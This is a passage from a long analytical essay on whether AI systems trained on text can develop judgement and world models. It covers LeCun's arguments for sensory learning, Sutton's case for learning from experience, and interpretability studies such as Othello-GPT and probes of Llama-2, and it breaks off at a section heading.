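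Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He thought this was because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement in animals, while abstract reasoning is recent and probably simpler than it feels. Ma and Narayanan write that AI still shows this pattern.

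Moravec's paradox is evidence that physical work will be difficult for text-trained systems, but it also weakens the general case that judgement needs a body. If reasoning is easier to build than physical skill, a machine could be good at planning a delivery route long before it could carry the boxes. It may still decide badly when a decision that looks abstract depends on physical facts, such as whether one person can lift the boxes.

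### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He compares the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen in 16,000 waking hours, and concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text" (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*). *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an earlier version of the calculation that used quite different figures.

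| Calculation | Text (bytes) | Sight in four years (bytes) | Sight compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's earlier figures, at 20 million bytes a second | about 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 50 times, by his count |
| LeCun's later figures, at 1 million bytes a second | about 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | about equal |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text, at 4 bytes a token, with the later rate for sight | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 × 10¹³ | less than half |

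A blog post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had checked the higher rate and found an estimate nearer 2 million bytes a second. The child's fiftyfold lead thus disappeared, but LeCun's conclusion stayed the same, which suggests that it never depended much on the ratio. There is still a contrast in time, because a child takes in about as much in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years.

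Bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. At LeCun's later rate, a camera watching the café for 12 hours a day would record about 16 trillion bytes in a year. A notebook with one sales figure per day would need about a thousand, and would contain most of what the manager wants to know when ordering bread. But the camera would also record customers who saw an empty shelf and left, whom the sales figures omit. The value of the extra bytes depends on the decision. Plenty of people blind from birth run businesses without any of the visual bytes that LeCun counts.

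According to Le, LeCun answers the complaint that video is repetitive by saying that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because it trains a model to predict one part of its data from another. Random static contains many bytes but nothing to predict, whereas a falling cup looks much the same from one frame to the next because it obeys physical laws. This is a reasonable defence of video as a source of knowledge, but it undermines the byte count as a measure of that knowledge, because static would score just as well.

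LeCun's argument about planning is better. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that a system needs a world model to plan. He added that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action". People who favor reading can agree that planning needs such predictions without agreeing that they must come from sensory data. To compare orders of 40 and 60 loaves, a café's system needs to predict sales and waste, which words and numbers describe well enough. But a robot carrying a full tray through the café has to predict how the tray will tilt, and words are far too coarse for that. LeCun's claim is therefore most convincing for physical control.

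### What AMI Labs has done

LeCun left Meta to pursue this approach and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language". The company announced a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. It is working with the healthcare company Nabla to simulate the complex operations of busy medical settings, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. Outsiders have had little to evaluate, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, names AMI Labs as a leading example of the field's secrecy.

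*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) reports a result that mostly concerns text. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of two related inputs together, and another term in the training objective keeps the model from giving every input the same embedding. The model predicts embeddings, so it never has to reproduce each word or pixel. Balestriero and LeCun trained a small text JEPA on descriptions of 940 million web images, without showing it the images, and treated different descriptions of the same image as related.

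They then measured how closely its representation of the world matched that of DINOv2, a model trained on images. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten most similar captions according to the text model, and counted how many appeared in both lists. The average overlap was 18.4%, compared with about 1% by chance. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger, scored 15.4%, and a model of the JEPA's size trained on the same texts to predict the next token scored 11.1%. A JEPA matched the next-token model's score with 42 times fewer training samples.

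This supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about the visible world. But the JEPA relied on information from outside the text. Its training required knowing which descriptions belonged to the same image, and an AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of every three descriptions. In a smaller comparison, replacing the captioner's descriptions with a paraphrase made from text alone cut the overlap from 10.7% to 6.0%. The theory also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, so the paper doesn't test LeCun's claim about planning.

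In an experiment that bears on Harnad's dictionary, Balestriero and LeCun took images from one half of a collection and captions from the other half, so that no caption belonged to any of the images. They used an existing method to rotate the caption embeddings until their overall shape fitted that of the image embeddings. With Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, the resulting map chose the right category out of ten for a new picture 83.4% of the time, compared with only 25.5% for the small next-token model. The structure of a large enough body of text therefore matches the visible world in roughly one way, and a learner with the dictionary and many unlabelled photographs could work out many of the words, though Harnad could fairly reply that the learner still needs the photographs.

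### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction doesn't need grounding, as language models show. The other three need symbols tied to some outside reality with consistent rules, but that reality could be entirely digital. They imagine a language model with tools and memory that has to earn money online. It could sell small programs, compare what each one earns and make more of the kinds that earn money.

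Their argument depends partly on how they define intelligence. To the objection that a machine without a body would lack physical intuition, they reply that intelligence doesn't require it. That reply doesn't help someone who needs advice on a physical task, such as moving a piano. They add that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that a body may be the only practical way. In the money-making example, the agent also relies on a cooperative human to transfer the funds and get past the websites' checks for bots. This doesn't defeat the argument, since many human managers also leave physical work to other people.

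Ma and Narayanan's claim that goals need grounding is less persuasive when applied to decisions made for someone else. A café owner can write down what a loaf costs and what it sells for, and a system can use those figures without goals of its own. Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. Their stronger objection is that an agent learns what causes what by acting, seeing what changes and acting again, and that a program without this loop can't generalize beyond its training. On that view, the café's system wouldn't need eyes or hands, but it would have to place some orders and find out what sold.

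## The case that judgement needs experience of one's own actions

A café system that places orders and receives the sales figures has the results of its own choices, which neither a library nor a camera can supply. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence consists largely of learning from such results. He made his best-known case against language models in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*.

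### What Sutton thinks is missing

Sutton told Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen". Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user will respond and get a prediction. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because nothing in the model changes when the answer turns out to be wrong.

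Sutton's claim is too strong when applied to text, since much writing reports what happened next. If a café's notebook says "rain, 40 ordered" and then gives the day's sales, a model predicting the next words has to predict the sales. But Sutton is right about the model's own advice. If it recommends 60 loaves and the café sells 20, it will recommend 60 again the next day unless someone gives it the sales figure.

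Sutton also thinks that language models have no goal. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, he answered that this isn't a real goal, because a model has no influence on the tokens it predicts. This matters in practice because a goal makes correction possible. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test any belief about what to do, including beliefs it got from people. Suppose some writers advise ordering extra bread on Fridays and others advise against it. A model can learn from them which advice is more common, but it can learn which works only if somebody also wrote down the results.

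Sutton's remaining objection is that the models don't learn while people use them. He bases this on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any mind that no training could cover it in advance. New employees become useful by learning what their particular clients like, "as opposed to what average people like". This describes the café manager's mistake well. The objection is also Sutton's most convincing, because it doesn't depend on any view of what language models understand.

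Sutton's argument from animals is weaker. He says that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that nobody can give an infant examples of how to move its muscles. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks hunting a seal in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to reason out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". That may be true of most of what a person does in a day, but it is much less true of pricing a menu or choosing between two drugs, where people rely heavily on what others have worked out.

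### The Era of Experience

Sutton had already set out an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with his former student David Silver, who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but they doubt that it can surpass people on many important tasks. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and that thinking for longer in the same terms wouldn't have corrected it. People made progress by running experiments and changing their minds.

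They propose that an agent should live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep for months and adjust its advice. This raises the problem of how to learn from a reward that may be years away. In the interview Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it expects from situation s onwards, and corrects it after every step:

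V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received during the step, s′ is the new situation and α is a small number that scales the correction. Patel had asked about a start-up that might sell for a billion dollars in ten years. If the chance of that is 1%, the start-up's value is $10 million. If signing a large customer raises the chance to 2%, the value rises to $20 million, the bracket equals the $10 million increase, and the agent can immediately credit whatever won the customer.

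But the agent has to know what a large customer is worth, and it can ultimately learn that only from start-ups that have succeeded or failed. One founder sees two or three of these in a lifetime, while a reader can find hundreds, even if successes are overrepresented. Learning from one's own results is therefore weakest for slow or one-off decisions, and reading is most useful for them.

Silver and Sutton also want grounded rewards, which measure the results of an action. When people score a model's answers, they usually judge the advice before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a good strategy that its judges don't appreciate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who ate the cake. A single measure can mislead. For example, a café that maximizes today's profit might sell stale bread. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest combining several measures to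 suit the user's goal and adjusting the combination based on the user's satisfaction.

Finally, the agent should plan with a world model that it keeps correcting from its own experience. Before suggesting a gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. The case for reading also involves lookahead, but here the agent checks its predictions against what happens.

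Silver has since left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin write that the company's planned "superlearner" will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn "in a world built to teach it". This plan is more radical than the 2025 paper, whose leading example was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

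A world built for teaching also brings back a problem that Silver and Sutton themselves described. Earlier reinforcement-learning systems mastered simulations but never moved on to open-ended reality. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". Javed, another former student, is Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, a company that wants agents to learn from real experience as they work. Javed accepts simulators if the agent builds them itself, because it can then fix them when they turn out wrong.

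### Experience without a body

Learning from one's own actions doesn't require a body. Sutton told Sequoia that a machine that learns from experience "could live entirely on the internet", and one of his examples was a system that gets better over time at routing packets of data. Such a system would choose a path, measure how long the packet took and adjust. That would meet Sutton's requirement, but the system wouldn't learn how a full tray tilts, which is the sort of knowledge LeCun thinks machines need. A model that watched years of video without ever choosing anything could gain that sort of knowledge but wouldn't meet Sutton's requirement. Neither would a robot whose program never changes, even though it has a body.

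The two demands therefore lead to different remedies for the café. If LeCun is right, the owner should install cameras. If Sutton is right, the ordering system needs to place orders and receive the sales figures, which can arrive as text. Text-only learning lacks this experience because the system didn't choose the actions it reads about, not because the results are text.

### Imitation as a starting point

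Patel's main objection in the interview was that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning has something to build on. Simple arithmetic strongly supports this. Suppose a task has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the system knows 100,000 tokens. A system that guesses at random will succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If a pretrained model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred will usually include some successes to strengthen. Real tasks often have many acceptable answers or give partial credit, which helps the random guesser, but rarely enough to make guessing practical.

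In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but industry needed them to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also points to AlphaGo, which learned from human games first and still became superhuman. AlphaZero later did better without any human games, using much more computing power.

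Patel overstates the similarity when he describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. When a model predicts the wrong token in pretraining, the text continues as its author wrote it, so the model is never trained on what would have followed from its own choice. But Patel's case doesn't depend on the comparison. He grants that the model is only learning what a person was likely to say, and asks whether this helps it learn from real results afterwards.

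One of Sutton's answers to Patel was that prior knowledge has to be about something, and that without a goal there's no truth for it to hint at. This seems wrong once reinforcement learning begins, because a belief can then be tested in a way that nobody had in mind when the model acquired it. Another answer was that success in mathematics doesn't carry over, because mathematical consequences follow from known rules while "the empirical world has to be learned". That is a fair warning against inferring from a model's Olympiad medals that it could run a shop.

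Sutton also appealed to history. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that improve with more computing power. He concedes that researchers could start with human knowledge and switch later, but says that in practice they become attached to it and get overtaken. He later told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His disagreement with Patel on this point is mostly about research strategy.

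Defenders of language models can add that current models already learn from outcomes through reinforcement learning. Sutton partly agrees. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he credited AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with "true creativity and true discovery", because a proof checker or a running program tests what they produce. This argument answers much of his criticism of the leading models of 2026, but defenders who use it concede that learning from text alone wasn't enough.

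Patel sees two limits to this training. Developers choose the tasks, so the model practices only what they thought of. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, the model also learns at most one bit from it, perhaps after writing tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton answered in the interview that an agent should learn from everything it observes as well as from the reward. A café manager, for example, can learn from when the last loaf sold and who asked for one afterwards, as well as from the day's profit.

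### Learning on the job

Whether current models learn in use depends on what counts as learning. A model that reads ten days of its own sales figures can change its order from 60 loaves to 40, although its internal numbers, or weights, stay the same. Patel told Sutton that models already adapt in this way within a single context, the text they can take into account at one time. Sutton is dismissive of the idea. When Sequoia's interviewer raised it, he answered, "Their weights never change." Yet he and Silver write in a footnote to their paper that reinforcement learning can work by any means, including "adapting in-context based on feedback". By that definition, a model that adjusts its order using its own sales figures is learning from experience.

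How much an agent can learn by keeping its experience in context depends on the job. A context of a million tokens could hold 137 years of café sales at 20 tokens a day. An office agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill it in 20 hours, and would then have to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. Some skills probably can't be captured in notes at all. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. They learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, and a note telling them to do so would have saved them little of that practice.

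The obvious solution is to keep changing the weights, but training on one new example can damage what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that the coding tool Cursor gets around it by updating a model on data pooled from many users, which doesn't let one user teach the model anything particular. Sutton's proposed cure has two parts:

- Each weight gets its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives.
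- The network keeps receiving new units with random settings, so that it doesn't lose its ability to learn.

Javed thinks developers couldn't simply apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one with it from the start. In a June 2025 lecture, reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that most algorithms in his own field, reinforcement learning, still can't learn continually either.

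### The middle position

Patel's view amounts to a middle position, in which text supplies the starting point and experience supplies the rest. Suppose the café manager wants to estimate average daily demand. Books about typical cafés suggest 48 loaves and the truth is 38, so reading is off by 10. Daily demand has a standard deviation of 14, so the average over n days is typically off by 14/√n, if the manager can see each day's full demand. Reading is therefore worth about two days in the café. A manager who gives weight w to the books and 1 − w to the observed days will typically be off by

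√[w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 14²/n]

The best value of w falls as the days go by. To choose it well, the manager needs a rough idea of how much cafés differ from the typical one, and books might provide that too.

| Days in the café | Books only | Experience only | Both, with the best weights | Both, always half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
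| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

In the last column, a manager who never stops trusting the books ends up with a worse estimate than one who never read them, which is the outcome that worries Sutton.

If reading plus lookahead is enough, a good model should gain little from a record of its own results. If Sutton is right about the long run, starting from text should bring no lasting advantage and may get in the way. If the middle position is right, a model trained on text should learn a new job in far fewer attempts than a system starting from nothing, and still improve a lot once it sees its own results. Its head start should disappear quickly where results are fast and easy to get, as in board games, and last longest where they are slow or rare, as with ten-year leases and unusual diseases. Evidence that models barely improve with feedback, or that systems starting from nothing catch up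 within a few attempts, would count against the middle position. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and their successors to follow Sutton's design.

### The questions that divide the positions

- **Is there a world model in text?** Sutskever thinks that predicting text well requires one. Sutton thinks a model of what people say is a different thing.
- **Does sensory and physical knowledge get through?** LeCun doubts that words carry enough of it.
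- **Can a system learn the effects of actions second-hand?** The written record is full of other people's choices and their results. Sutton wants the learner to make the choices.
- **Does lookahead fill the gaps?** Or does it only reason more carefully from the wrong numbers?
- **Does performance hold up in new and real settings?** These range from games such as ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules by acting, to working shops and clinics.

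## Whether text-trained models contain a model of the world

Researchers can test part of the disagreement between Sutskever and Sutton about world models by looking inside a trained network. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. If the model tracks the situation a text describes, the activations should reflect that situation.

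### How probing works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that reads a café's till receipts keeps track of how many loaves are left. They could use a method called probing:

1. They run thousands of days' receipts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a simple predictor, the probe, to work out the number of loaves left from those activations. The model itself doesn't change.
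3. They test the probe on days it hasn't seen.
4. They change the activations so that the probe's answer drops from ten loaves to none, let the model continue, and check whether it now predicts that the next customer leaves without bread.

The first three steps show only that the information is present in the activations. A network computes its activations from the text, so they carry a lot of information about the text whether or not the network needs it. The receipts, for example, also show the time of each sale, from which an astronomer could work out the height of the sun, though selling bread doesn't require it. A powerful probe might also work out the information itself, so researchers prefer linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

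There can be a large gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight points in their training. From the earliest point, a linear probe could almost perfectly read the variable that the answer to each test question depended on. But pushing the models' activations in the probe's direction had no clear effect on their answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. It made the answers worse in four and better in one. Xun used a deliberately simple push at a single layer, so a more elaborate edit might have worked.

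An edit that changes a model's behavior may be weak evidence of a world model if it also disturbs everything else. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that in a model that predicts events step by step, a single edit should also lead the model to predict the right sequence of later events.

### A game board that the network never saw

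The best-known positive result comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or any description of the board.

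After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy, excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

They then tested whether probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% or more on an untrained network. Training had therefore led the network to represent something like the board.

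The fourth step showed that the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, because they never occurred in training.

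*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc therefore changes category every turn, and no fixed set of weights can pick out its color. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, and left only 0.10 errors per position.

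Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This matters because making decisions requires a model that predicts changes, whereas researchers in this field often use "world model" to mean only a record of where things are. For example, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which reports further support for the Othello result, defines a world model as a representation or mapping of a world.

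The network also has shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in those positions. The network seems to have learned both a model of the board and some shortcuts that don't depend on it.

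### Places and dates in an ordinary language model

Othello-GPT learned from written records alone, but a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, and ordinary writing rarely specifies anything so fully. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) examined the internals of Llama-2, a family of general language models from Meta, using the base versions, which had learned only to predict text.

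In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark gave language models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. On places not used to train the probe, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, meaning it accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. The R² was 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, such as schools and bridges. A similar probe predicted when historical figures had died, with an R² of 0.84.

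A model could do well on this test without having a map. If it encoded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates and supply the geography itself. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training and tested it on places there. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true position than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. The share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, so the probe still did much better than guessing. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned real geometry.

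They also found that some neurons, the network's individual units, respond to places or dates. In one experiment, they gave the smallest model the name of a famous song, film or book, followed by the words "was written in 19". They could change the decade the model predicted by fixing a single "time neuron" at different values, which shows that this information affects what the model writes.

The New York result is more relevant to the café. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole borough, the probe did only a little better than chance, at 43%. The largest model did better on the city than the smallest, whose R² was 0.22, and models of 2026 were trained on far more text than Llama-2. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the written record, which contains a lot about countries and famous cities and very little about any particular street.

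### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good world model from a bad one. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from "noisy" shortest routes, which allow for traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

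On the usual tests, all three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. They almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. On new trips, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues explain why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore added a harder test. If two different routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same onward directions after both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

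| Training routes | Probe reads the intersection | Same onward directions accepted | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network's training routes averaged about 40 tokens. If the test routes were similar, roughly two thirds would have contained no detour when the chance of one was 1% per turn. The network completed about that share, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make it fail.

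When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the third network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Scattered mistakes can't explain this, because adding mistakes at the same rate to correct routes gave a much better map. Yet this was the network that coped with detours, so a badly flawed map can be good enough if the training covered enough unusual situations.

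The third network had the most training data, 4.7 billion tokens, but quantity probably isn't the main reason it succeeded. The second network was the same size and had 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the first, yet it handled detours no better. Variety seems to matter more. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

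This is a problem for text-only learning, because people mostly write about sensible choices. Many café owners describe ordering 40 loaves on a wet day, but few order 400 to see what happens. Writing also includes mistakes, accidents and fiction, so it is more varied than a list of shortest routes, but nobody knows whether it is varied enough.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models of the time with puzzles about seating three people. When the clues fixed everyone's seat, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, the models often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. On a scale where 1 means full consistency, the eight models scored between 0.08 and 0.53, and GPT-4 scored 0.21. Developers had tuned several of these models to follow instructions, so the weakness remained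 even after training that went beyond learning from text alone.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a case in which scientists know exactly what the underlying model should be. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

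F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, describes the difference as one between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict forces. Many rules can fit a few examples, so the rule a network learns from them shows what it had already learned. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to predict the forces correctly.

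The model's force predictions were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law of gravitation every time.

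A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around the same sun, so the network had little need to learn the planets' masses to predict their positions. This made the test demanding in one respect, because the force depends on those masses. But it can't explain why the law left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the coordinates it was given.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on Othello. They gave the networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A transformer (the design that language models use) scored 0.70 out of 1 on treating identical boards alike after training on 20 million games, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Training on the games did help some other designs. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the right legal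 moves, having recovered "enough of" the board to do its original task.

This is consistent with the earlier Othello results. The board can be represented in a model's activations and affect its predicted moves even if the model doesn't build on that representation when learning a new task. This matters for decisions because good advice often requires applying old knowledge to a question that didn't come up in training.

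### Studies of language models in 2026

Researchers have since looked for the same things in general language models. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on described layouts, rotations and movements, without letting them write out their reasoning. Information about layouts peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the last layers. A probe for relative positions in Qwen reached an R² of 0.37, while rotations were hardly readable. An and colleagues conclude that such information can affect the answers but is short-lived, differs from task to task and has only a weak influence on the final prediction.

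The fading may be less of a failure than it sounds, because the last layers need only the answer, not the whole scene. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) gives some evidence for this using activation patching, a method explained in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers run the model once on a prompt it answers correctly and once on a prompt altered to spoil the answer, then copy activations from the first run into the second. If the right answer comes back, those activations were carrying the information. *Who Is Left of Whom?* applies this method to scenes with three objects, and compares a text-only language model with models that can also process images. When the objects swapped places, the position of the activations that restored the right answer shifted across the layers, from the description of the scene to the objects named in the question and then to the final token, just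 before the answer.

An and colleagues' results also illustrate a limit of probes, which can't show whether a model will turn what it has encoded into a usable answer. The probe for relative positions did slightly better on Llama, with an R² of 0.38, than on Qwen, but Llama answered only 4% of the questions about relative positions correctly, compared with Qwen's 49%. Llama's score is far below what guessing would give on a multiple-choice test, so it probably mostly failed to give answers in the required form.

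These studies don't change the overall conclusion much. They find information about the situation in general language models, and sometimes find that the models use it, but they don't find one coherent model of the world that serves every task. An and Xun also studied only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

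### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can work out a model of its world from those choices, without looking at its activations.

The theorem assumes a simple world with a finite number of states. The agent can always see the current state, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent must also be competent at many goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and either-or choices between sequences. On each goal, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its allowed rate of failure.

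The either-or choices reveal the probabilities. Suppose a café agent always pursues the likelier of two goals. For the next ten dry days, with 40 loaves ordered each day, it can aim to sell out on at least eight days or on fewer than eight, and it chooses "at least eight". When the threshold rises to nine, it chooses "fewer than nine". The chance of selling out on a dry day must then be between about 74% and 84%. Using 100 days instead of ten would narrow the chance to within about one percentage point.

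The theorem also covers agents that sometimes choose badly. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true probability is 0.8, the goals have up to 100 sub-goals, and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is off by at most 0.06. The better the agent does at long goals, the more accurate its implicit model must be, although the model can still miss rare events. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

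This counts against Brooks's idea that an intelligent robot does not need an internal model, at least for agents that pursue many long-term goals. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Their choices may reveal nothing about how the world works. The original proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which a café manager cannot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation.

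The theorem doesn't help either side much in the dispute about text, because it starts from an agent that is already competent. The proof works the same way whether the agent learned from books, video or its own mistakes. If a text-trained agent did well at a wide range of long tasks, the theorem would imply that its choices contain a good model of its environment. But the theorem doesn't establish whether text is enough to produce such an agent. It also doesn't show that the agent consults the model when it plans, since the model may exist only as a pattern in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues do make an argument that favors Sutton, which is that an agent will need to do some of its learning as it acts when nobody can feasibly learn in advance how a domain works.

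### Which decisions a partial model can support

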